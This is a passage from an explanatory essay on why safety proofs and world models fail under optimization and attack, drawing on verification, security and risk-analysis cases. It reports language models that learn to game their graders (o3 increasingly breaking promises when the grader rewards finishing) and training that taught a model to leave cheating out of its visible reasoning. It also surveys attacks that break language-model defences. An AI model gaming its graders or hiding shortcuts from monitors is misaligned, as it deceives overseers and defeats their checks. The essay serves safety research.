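The possibility of severe harm has the opposite effect. Suppose one step can be worth anything from 0 to 1,000 points, because a bad step can destroy that much value. The formula requires rewards between 0 and 1, so the engineers must divide both the rewards and the tolerance by 1,000. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the exact safe horizon is less than four steps. A model accurate enough to plan a cleaning route may therefore be far too inaccurate to plan around a rare catastrophe.

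### A wrong ranking and a safety limit

A guarantee based on an imperfect model may still be useful even if the model is exploitable, because exploitability concerns which of two policies is better, while a safety guarantee usually concerns whether one policy stays within a limit.

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.00001 in every situation any policy can reach, and a verifier proves that, in the model, a policy has at most a 0.1% chance of entering the nursery within 1,000 steps. The chance that the model and the world diverge during those steps is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.00001$, or 1%, so the real chance of entering the nursery is at most 1.1%. This bound holds for every policy that passes, including one the planner picked because the model overestimated how well it would clean.

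So a model can support a safety guarantee over 1,000 steps even though that is well beyond the safe horizon for a tolerance of 0.1. The planner may choose a policy that cleans less than the model predicts, but the policy cannot exceed the 1.1% limit. Engineers who need a real limit of 2% could ask for a proof of 1% in the model and leave the other 1% for the model's error.

If faster policies are riskier and score higher, the best-scoring policy that passes will often be close to the risk limit, so no one should expect the planner to leave any of the risk it is allowed unused. Drivers in a hurry similarly tend to drive close to the speed limit.

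The 1.1% limit follows only if 0.00001 is a uniform bound, not an average one. If the world model returns a set of distributions that always includes the true one, the proof needs no correction. Planning methods exist for such sets, but someone still has to show that the set is wide enough.

### Agents trained inside a learned game

The phrase "model exploitation" became common after a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained an agent to survive inside the imitation. The agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from throwing fireballs or made fireballs vanish as they formed. It survived about 2,100 time steps in the imitation but fewer than 200 in the real game, roughly as long as a player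 who moves at random.

The researchers then made the imitation more random, so that tricks that relied on its exact errors no longer worked reliably. The agent's survival time fell to about 900 steps in the imitation but rose to about 1,100 in the real game. Like a conservative world model, the more random imitation was harder than the real game.

Nobody had told the agent to look for errors. The imitation overstated how well certain movements worked, and training selected those movements.

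Playing the real game exposed the mistake at once, but real experience does not correct every error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems whose actions determine the data they learn from. Such a system acts on its current model, then adopts whichever of its possible models best fits the resulting data. If none of the possible models is right, the system can get stuck with a wrong one, because acting on that model keeps producing evidence for it.

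Their main example is a language model that agrees with users who are mistaken. If the system can't represent the difference between approval and accuracy, it treats each pleased user as further evidence that agreeing is correct. A cleaning robot with no sensor for scratches could have a similar problem. Every fast run would make it more confident that speed produces clean floors, so more data wouldn't correct the error. Ross and Bagnell proposed testing in the situations the policy leads to, but this works only if the tests measure the harm.

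### Language models that learn about their graders

Developers train language models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a *grader*, usually an automatic one, scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores are a proxy for what the developers want, so the grader's mistakes play the same role as errors in a world model. A language model that aims to get a high score seeks out the mistakes that raise its score, while one that aims to do the task encounters mistakes only by chance.

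The two policies are hard to tell apart because they behave identically whenever the grader is right. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies on different invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

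The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. With an early version of o3, the copy whose grader supposedly rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more than earlier versions did. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against developers, so the versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Training it to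 cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that selection by a grader can produce a policy that depends on the grader's preferences, but weaker evidence about products, because developers add safety training before release and the strength of the trend varied between tests. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a more encouraging report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

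A fall in observed cheating can mean that a system cheats less or that it cheats less visibly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example of the second from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

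If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, words related to cheating stayed about as frequent throughout. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement, although the solutions showed more signs of cheating than before.

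### Searching until a verifier accepts

A developer can also search by generating policies until a verifier accepts one. Suppose that a share $g$ of the candidate policies are good, meaning that they are safe and do the job, and that the verifier accepts all of these. It also wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the bad ones. Among accepted policies, the share that are bad is

$$\frac{f(1-g)}{g + f(1-g)}.$$

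If a verifier wrongly accepts one bad policy in every 1,000 it checks, the share of accepted policies that are bad depends on how many candidates are good. If half are good, about 0.1% of the accepted policies are bad. If only one in 1,000 is good, the share rises to about 50%, and if one in a million is good, to 99.9%. If the task is impossible, every accepted policy is bad, and the search will find one after about 1,000 attempts.

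A correct proof checker never accepts a false proof, so its $f$ is zero relative to the world model, and the developer can search for as long as the budget allows. In the real world, $f$ includes every unsafe policy that the model wrongly shows to be safe. In the robot's first world model, "forward" always moved it one tile, so a policy that drove right up to the nursery door had a valid proof. If the owner demands cleaning so thorough that hardly any safe policy can provide it, most of the policies that pass may be unsafe in this way.

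How much to trust an accepted policy therefore depends partly on how many candidates the verifier rejected. If the verifier accepts a share $r$ of all candidates, at most $f/r$ of those it accepts are bad. When $f$ is one in 1,000, this limit is 1% if the verifier accepts one candidate in ten, but 100% if it accepts one in 1,000, which rules nothing out. An auditor who sees only the accepted policy and its proof can't calculate this limit.

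The calculation also assumes that the search draws its candidates in the same way as the tests that measured $f$. This is often false for a *learned verifier*, a neural network trained on examples of good and bad work. Such a verifier usually produces a score, and a search can adjust its candidates to raise that score instead of drawing them at random, as Ford and colleagues did when they found errors in image classifiers within 200 steps. The verifier's mistakes also tend to follow patterns, so once a search has found one kind of bad policy that passes, it can produce many more.

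Kwa and colleagues found that a scoring model for language was somewhat resistant to this kind of search. They ran 1,000 rounds of a method that changes a text piece by piece to raise its score. The best text scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3 for ordinary answers, so the search did not find the enormous scores that would indicate heavy tails. But a policy can get past a verifier with any score above the acceptance threshold.

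Retraining a learned verifier on the bad policies that got past it lowers $f$ for policies of that kind, but the next search can still find the mistakes that remain. It is safer to let the learned verifier suggest promising candidates and require a proof from a separate checker before accepting any of them. The learned verifier's mistakes then waste computing time but can't make an unproved policy pass.

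## What attackers have done to systems with proofs

A separate proof checker keeps out bad policies only if the checker is *sound*, meaning it never accepts a proof of something false. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted, computer-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid because it depended on a bug in the *kernel* of Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The kernel is the part of Lean that checks every step, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to trust it.

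People who don't want to trust one program can run a second checker written by someone else, but the false disproof also passed a week-old version of Lean's main external checker, nanoda. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' explanation that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check that nanoda made, nanoda skipped a different one, and the disproof's faulty step was hidden where neither program would detect it. Lean (2026) released a corrected version on 28 July.

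Six days earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. In September they blocked three more ways to prove a false theorem, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models and reported. One of the three worked only on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

All three September bugs require deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing honest proofs would almost never trigger one, so anyone estimating the checker's failure rate from ordinary use would have put it close to zero. But someone who wants to prove a false theorem needs only one such input, because anything follows from a contradiction.

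Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that went through Lean's compiler. The proof used a feature that runs compiled code to save time, so trusting it meant assuming that the compiler was correct too. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and anyone who checked the list could have seen this extra one. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle.

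### A Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

A proof can be correct and still omit what an attacker exploits. When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to confirm that both know the password and to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved this handshake secure in 2005, and Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that nobody published an attack on it for more than a decade. Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found one that affected almost every device with protected Wi-Fi.

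The 2005 theorem established that the key stays secret, but not that a device installs it only once. Radio messages get lost, so the access point resends one of the handshake messages if it gets no reply. Many devices responded by installing the same key again and resetting their packet counter. The encryption is safe only if the counter never repeats under one key. An attacker who caused the repetition could read some of the traffic without learning the key, so the theorem remained true.

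Interference could also make a device reinstall its key without an attacker. This presumably happened now and then for years and did no harm because nobody was listening for it. As with the protocols Anderson and Needham studied, the gap became dangerous only when someone could produce the rare sequence on demand.

Researchers later built a formal model of Wi-Fi in which the attacker can exploit repeated counters. The work took about 12 person-months. The model reproduced the known attacks when it left out the repairs. After adding the repairs, the researchers proved that the keys shared by a device and its access point were secure against a much larger class of attacks. In 2021 Vanhoef published further flaws in Wi-Fi, this time in how devices split and reassemble packets.

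### Hardware beneath verified software

A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps what a program writes there. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) broke this assumption in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three manufacturers. Memory cells sit so close together that activating one row many times can disturb the charge in the next row and change its contents. As few as 139,000 activations between refreshes were enough. In 2015, researchers at Google used this effect, called *Rowhammer*, to let an ordinary program take control of a computer.

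Ordinary programs seldom use one row of memory this intensively, so manufacturers could learn little from normal use about what a hostile program could do. Verification does not protect a program from this attack, because the proof applies only to a machine whose memory never changes unless a program writes to it.

Other attacks leave the program's results correct and get information from how the machine produces them, for example from the time a calculation takes or the electricity it uses. Such a leak is called a *side channel*. *Spectre*, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, is a family of side channels in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but running those instructions has still changed which data are in its fast memory. Another program can detect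 this change by timing its own operations, and may be able to work out a secret from it.

Most proofs of software can't rule out leaks through timing, because their model of the processor has no clock. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved in 2009 that its code does what its specification requires, and later proved that it prevents forbidden flows of information between programs. They stated that the second proof did not cover timing.

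Cryptographers had known for decades that a program's running time can leak its secret key, so they wrote *constant-time* code, which runs the same sequence of steps whatever the key is. That assumes the same steps always take the same time. In 2022 the Hertzbleed paper showed that they may not, because a power-saving feature adjusts the processor's speed to the power it draws, which depends partly on the data. The attack recovered keys from constant-time code for an encryption scheme called SIKE.

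### Where the bugs were in verified programs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues investigated which assumptions fail in practice. They examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers, each with a machine-checked proof, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications and two in the verification tools.

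None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, although the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results, and one shim packed clients' requests in a way that could let a client insert extra commands. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a testing tool for the interfaces of the verified code. The tool could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, so the developers could have tested most of the assumptions that failed.

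The best-known evidence for verification comes from compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 new bugs. Every conventional compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

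CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Random testing that used six years of processor time found no wrong translations in its verified core, but did find errors in the front end, which the proof did not then cover. The tests also showed that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number within one instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the real processor doesn't have. These did no harm because the next program in the chain rejected them. Because the tests were random, the clean result for the core is weaker evidence that it would withstand an attacker.

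*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a more purposeful search, a 2026 trial in which an AI agent tried to break a data-compression program called lean-zip. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation so that the testing agent would not know the code was verified, then left the agent to attack it over a weekend.

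The agent ran about 106 million tests and wrote 48 hostile files modelled on known flaws in similar programs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's unverified code for reading archive headers, which could crash if a file gave a false size for its contents. The other was in the *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

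Proof can also find bugs that a search misses. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that formally verifying parts of the company's blockchain software exposed errors that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company is not a neutral judge of its own methods, but the result is unsurprising, since a proof attempt has to deal with every case, including any that a reviewer might skip.

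### The helicopter that a red team could not take over

The US military research agency DARPA arranged one of the few trials in which professional attackers failed to break into a partly verified system. Its HACMS programme, which began in 2012, rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. At the start, a *red team* of hired attackers could easily take over the aircraft. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) reports that the red team failed to take over the helicopter after engineers had rebuilt its software.

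The red team had six weeks to attack Little Bird in 2015 and began with access to one part of its computer system. The attackers could not get from there into the systems that fly the aircraft. To do so, they had to break the separation that the seL4 kernel kept between the parts, and the kernel's proof covers that separation.

The engineers didn't need to verify all of the helicopter's software. They left the less important parts unverified and assumed that an attacker might control them. This is a conservative world model of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, because the proof allows for the worst possible behavior from the camera computer. The six-week trial was short compared with the twelve years it took to find the Wi-Fi flaw, but it gave attackers access inside the machine from the start, which few real attackers have.

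### Ciphers and hardness assumptions

Nobody has proved outright that any encryption system in everyday use is secure. For many public-key systems, like the encryption in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, cryptographers prove a *reduction*. They show that any method of breaking the system would yield a method of solving a certain mathematical problem about as quickly. The *hardness assumption* is that nobody can solve that problem in a feasible time.

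Unlike a 6-metre design wave, this hardness assumption covers every attack of the kind the proof describes, including attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the attacker's computing power is limited. But engineers can measure waves, whereas the main evidence for a hardness assumption is that capable people have tried and failed to solve the problem.

*Symmetric* ciphers, in which both sides share one key, usually have no reduction to a simpler problem, but they have a better record. In 2001 the US standards institute NIST adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which is still the usual choice. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, and cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) presented an attack on seven rounds that its AI model had made 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones.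 The attack still requires a victim to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, which would take about a million billion years at a billion messages a second. The full cipher also has at least three more rounds.

The same publication reported a more serious attack on HAWK, a proposed *digital signature* scheme, which is a method of proving who sent a message. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000 in computing, Claude found a symmetry in its underlying problem that nobody had exploited. This reduced the work of recovering a key for the smallest version from about $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. Recovering larger keys is still infeasible, and nobody was using HAWK yet. SIKE, the scheme in the Hertzbleed attack, was also a candidate when researchers broke it completely in an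 hour on a laptop.

The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that designers of symmetric ciphers can make them as messy as they like, which gives an attacker little to work with. But a public-key system needs a neat mathematical structure with a hidden shortcut for the owner of the key. People know only a handful of suitable structures, and Green thinks too few people have studied even the older ones for us to be certain that no good attacks remain to be found.

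In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", but are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had already told the US government. In the first half of 2027, they plan to move their own systems to NIST's *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The new weaknesses don't affect those standards.

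The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that neither they nor the government have explained whether the findings weaken a mathematical assumption or break it. So outsiders can't yet tell how much of the old guarantee is left. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If a hardness assumption fails next year, stored messages sent ten years ago also lose its protection, whereas a flood that breaches a sea wall doesn't undo the protection the wall gave in earlier years.

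The post-quantum standards have a problem of their own, which the joint statement describes as unrelated. Several of them depend on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, and use specially structured ones for efficiency. The best practical attacks ignore the structure, as Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains, so designers treated structured lattices as being about as hard as general ones. In November Anthropic shared a method by which a quantum computer could exploit the structure. For a lattice whose structured parts have size $n$, with the number of parts fixed, the number of steps grows as

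$$n^{O(\log n)},$$

which is far slower than the exponential growth that cryptographers expected. If the formula were simply $n^{\log_2 n}$, then $n = 256$, the value in two of the standards, would give $2^{64}$ steps. But the $O$ hides a large constant. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions.

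The standards therefore remain in place, though one reason for confidence in them is weaker. CIRG expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever work at the sizes in use. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. It also advises combining schemes that rely on different mathematical problems.

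### Go programs and other learned systems

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had no proof of its strength, but its long record of playing above the level of the best humans might pass for a guarantee. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent.

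It won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudges, typically ones where a group of stones forms a ring. Such positions hardly ever arise when both players are trying to play well. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained KataGo on the kind of position attackers had exploited, trained it through repeated rounds against new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Each defence helped against existing attackers, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third.

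Research on image classifiers has followed the same course for longer. Its main lesson concerns adaptive evaluation, in which the tester knows how a defence works and designs an attack for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) got past all 13 of the defences it tested. These had been published at leading conferences, and most of their inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

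Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, gives an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. One published defence seemed to make a classifier more accurate under attack, but its inventors had tested it against an ineffective attack. When Carlini changed one character in the test code to reverse the attack's direction, accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

Carlini also thinks adversarial tests are useful when nobody expects an enemy. If a determined attacker can't cause a failure, he argues, then "randomness alone is also not going to make it work". But a failure that an attacker can cause may happen too rarely by chance to matter, as with a bug in Lean that honest mathematicians never run into.

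### What the surviving proofs had in common

In most of the software cases, attackers and testers found something the theorem did not cover or had assumed, rather than showing that the theorem was false. This happened to well-made proofs as well as careless ones, so the quality of the mathematics doesn't explain why Little Bird withstood attack and Wi-Fi did not.

A better explanation is whether the theorem rules out what the attacker wants. The red team wanted to reach the flight controls from another part of the computer, and seL4's proof rules that out unless one of its assumptions is false. The Wi-Fi attackers wanted to read people's traffic, which they could do without learning the key that the theorem proved secret. Engineers can look for such gaps in advance by writing down what an attacker would want and checking whether it could happen without contradicting the theorem.

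The surviving systems also had assumptions that were few or had already withstood much hostile testing. CompCert's core relies on a model of a processor, and manufacturers document their processors in detail. Confidence in AES rests on 25 years of failed attacks. A household robot's world model would have to describe floors, furniture and children. The robot's untested assumptions might far outnumber its proved steps, which would make nearly all of the system shim, in the terms of Fonseca and colleagues' study.

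The record is biased towards systems that break. Someone who spends a year attacking a verified program and finds nothing has little to publish, and nobody knows how often this has happened. Fonseca and colleagues chose three systems, and Carlini's teams chose which defences to attack, so neither set of results gives a failure rate for verified programs or defences in general. Criminals and spies bias the record the other way, because they usually keep the flaws they find secret. CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Until they and others do, we can learn much more from the record about where proofs fail than about how often they fail.

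## Risk estimates, margins and redundancy against an opponent who chooses

Most safety engineering tools start from a failure rate. Engineers use it to decide where to spend money, how much margin to leave and how many backups to install. After an accident they repair whatever broke and expect the rate to fall. They developed these methods for storms, worn parts and honest mistakes. An opponent who watches the defence and reacts to it changes how useful each method is, and can make a few of them harmful.

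### Probabilities that an attacker can act on

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security began to estimate the risk of terrorism much as nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident. A common formula is

$$\text{Risk} = P(A) \times P(S \mid A) \times C,$$

where $P(A)$ is the probability of an attack, $P(S \mid A)$ the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and $C$ the loss from a success. Intelligence analysts supply the probability of an attack.

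Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended this practice against a committee that wanted to work out attack probabilities from terrorists' goals instead. They argued that numbers are at least clearer than words. In 1951 American intelligence officers called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", but the officers who had agreed on the phrase later turned out to have had odds in mind ranging from 20% to 80%. Ezell and colleagues accepted that terrorists adapt, and proposed estimating probabilities for the present defences and re-estimating them after each change. They saw "no fundamental difference" between such estimates and those for natural or engineered systems.

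*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attacks differ from earthquakes because an attacker can respond to the risk estimate. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they look too difficult. Only the third attack could then happen. A less confident attacker might instead copy whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed, so their prediction would come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

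Secrecy would prevent both outcomes, but the attacker may also know things that the defenders don't. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it worked. The defenders can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans or to 200,000 for both. Since B is more likely to work, it seems that they should protect only against B.

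But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise the attacker tries A. The table gives the expected deaths for three assumptions about the attacker's research. In the last row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work and does not attack if neither would.

| What the attacker can find out first | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, all protection against B | Expected deaths, protection split |
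|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 72% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 72% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defenders who don't know which row they are in can't assign a single correct probability to plan B. Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimization*, choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all the probabilities that fit what the defenders know. Here that defence is to split the protection, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths.

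The last row has the lowest chance of an attack, but not the lowest chance of deaths. A well-informed attacker attacks less often but never fails, so a successful attack is more likely in the last row than in the first. Brown and Cox describe the last row as having the lowest risk because there is a 28% chance that no attack takes place.

Ezell and Collins objected in a letter that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis and that analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and that nobody can take account of knowledge they lack. The letter also cited a military forecasting system with a target of 80% accuracy. Crude models that predict present conditions will continue miss the start of every new conflict, yet an evaluation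 of the system quoted by Brown and Cox found that such models could almost reach the target.

Brown and Cox are right in principle, but a counterexample can't show how often real estimates mislead. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. Ezell and colleagues wanted analysts to have game theory among their tools, and Brown and Cox's example relies on probabilities of 30% and 60% that a plan would work. Brown and Cox reject only a fixed probability for what the attacker will choose to do.

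### Forty units of protection for three sites

The best way to divide a protection budget also depends on whether the threat is chance or a strategist. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared the two cases for a defender with several sites, assuming that each unit of protection has a constant effect. In their model, a defender facing chance should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing a strategist should spread it to reduce the greatest damage the strategist could still do.

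Suppose three sites would lose 100, 80 and 60 units if struck. Of past strikes, 60% hit the first site, 30% the second and 10% the third. The defender has 40 units of protection, each of which removes one unit of loss.

A unit spent on the first site saves 0.6 on average, against 0.3 on the second and 0.1 on the third, so against chance all 40 should go to the first. But that leaves losses of 60, 80 and 60, and an attacker would strike the second site. Against an attacker, a unit helps only if it lowers the largest remaining loss. The first 20 units should therefore go to the first site, which brings its loss down to 80, the same as the second's, and the other 20 should go in equal shares to the two sites.

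| Protection | Losses that remain | Average loss if chance picks the site | Loss if an attacker picks the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 80, 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 40 on the first site | 60, 80, 60 | 66 | 80 |
| 30 on the first, 10 on the second | 70, 70, 60 | 69 | 70 |
| In proportion to the original losses | 83, 67, 50 | 75 | 83 |

Proportional shares do worse here than either of the other plans on both measures, although they look fair and are common in practice. Golany and colleagues likewise found that proportional allocation matched neither of their solutions.

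The example also shows a difficulty with re-estimating probabilities after each change. If the defender puts all 40 units on the first site, the attacker turns to the second. If the defender then moves all 40 units there, that leaves 100 at the first site, and the attacker goes back. Reassessment works better if the defender anticipates the attacker's response before placing each unit, which leads to the split of 30 and 10, but that is already game theory.

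Hedging against an attacker costs 3 units of average loss and saves 10 units if there is one. If the probability that the threat is strategic is $q$, the split is better when

$$69(1-q) + 70q < 66(1-q) + 80q,$$

which means when $q$ is above 3/13, or about 23%. A defender who is 70% sure of facing only chance should still plan for an attacker.

Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, modelled how to divide a $675 million defence budget among 47 American urban areas when the defender doesn't know whether the attacker is strategic. A strategic attacker sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, while a non-strategic attacker chooses targets with fixed probabilities. In one case, spending $100 million on a city cuts an attack's chance of success to 37%. A successful attack would cost $413 million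 in New York, $115 million in Chicago and $57 million in San Francisco.

If the government is sure that the attacker will strike New York or Chicago with equal probability, regardless of their defenses, it should spend its whole budget on those two cities. This lowers the expected loss in each to about $7.5 million. But it leaves San Francisco unprotected, so a strategic attacker would strike there and cause a loss of $57 million. An allocation designed for a strategic attacker protects six cities and leaves an expected loss of about $21 million in each. This allocation is better unless there is at least a 73% chance that the attacker is non-strategic.

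That was the lowest threshold in their twelve main cases. When they varied the budget from nothing to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, although they acknowledge it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. In nine of the twelve, the non-strategic attacker strikes only the one, two or five most valuable cities, which a budget designed for a strategic attacker protects anyway. In the other three, it strikes all 47 areas with equal probability, and both budgets give the same expected loss. Earthquakes need not follow either pattern. Shan and Zhuang also assume that the government knows the fixed probabilities and values every city exactly as the attacker does, and they warn that game-theoretic models can be hard to apply to problems of realistic size.

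### When better protection raises the expected loss

Real defenders often don't know what an attacker values. Bier (2005) analysed such a defender in *Choosing What to Protect* and found that a site can be too secure.

Suppose that an attack on a museum would cost the country 10 and an attack on a power station 100. Half of all potential attackers care only about the power station. The other half value both equally and go wherever they are likelier to succeed. An attack on the power station has a 50% chance of success and an attack on the museum 60%. The expected loss is then

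$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 100 = 28.$$

Now the museum hires better guards, who reduce the chance of success there to 40%. Every attacker goes to the power station, and the expected loss rises to 50. The country would be worse off even if the guards worked for nothing. The museum still benefits, because its own expected loss falls from 3 to zero. Bier concludes that one authority should decide how to protect all the sites, rather than leave it to each owner.

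Protecting one site from attack can increase the risk to others, but protecting it from floods doesn't, unless a new embankment diverts water to the neighbours. Raising a museum's floor, for example, doesn't make the power station more likely to flood.

### What a margin does to an attacker

A margin makes failure from natural hazards less likely. If each extra metre of sea wall makes floods ten times rarer, three extra metres make them a thousand times rarer. When the threat is a deliberate attack, a margin instead increases the resources an attacker needs to succeed.

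If guards move a building's lorry barrier from 50 metres away to 100 metres, a bomber needs about eight times as much explosive to produce the same blast pressure at the wall, because the required amount grows with the cube of the distance. That could be more than the lorry can carry, in which case the margin prevents the attack entirely. If the bomber can easily get a bigger lorry, the extra distance achieves very little. To estimate how much the extra 50 metres reduce the risk, an engineer has to find out what resources attackers have, which a count of past bombings won't show.

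A huge reduction in random failures may correspond to only a modest increase in the effort an attacker needs, as it did for the noisy images Ford and colleagues analysed.

Unlike storms, attackers can also wait for the margin to shrink. Suppose the chance that a break-in would succeed varies from day to day, evenly between 0 and 100%, as guards fall ill and cameras break. A burglar who comes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day with at least a 90% chance succeeds 95% of the time, after an average wait of ten days. Brown and Cox use this to criticise the standard risk formula, because the probability of success "given that an attack occurs" depends on what the attacker is waiting for.

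An optimizer may use up a margin without any intent to defeat it, just as the cleaning robot's planner tends to use all the risk it is allowed. The engineers can protect a spare tile of stopping distance by making it a constraint that every plan must satisfy.

### Backups and shared weaknesses

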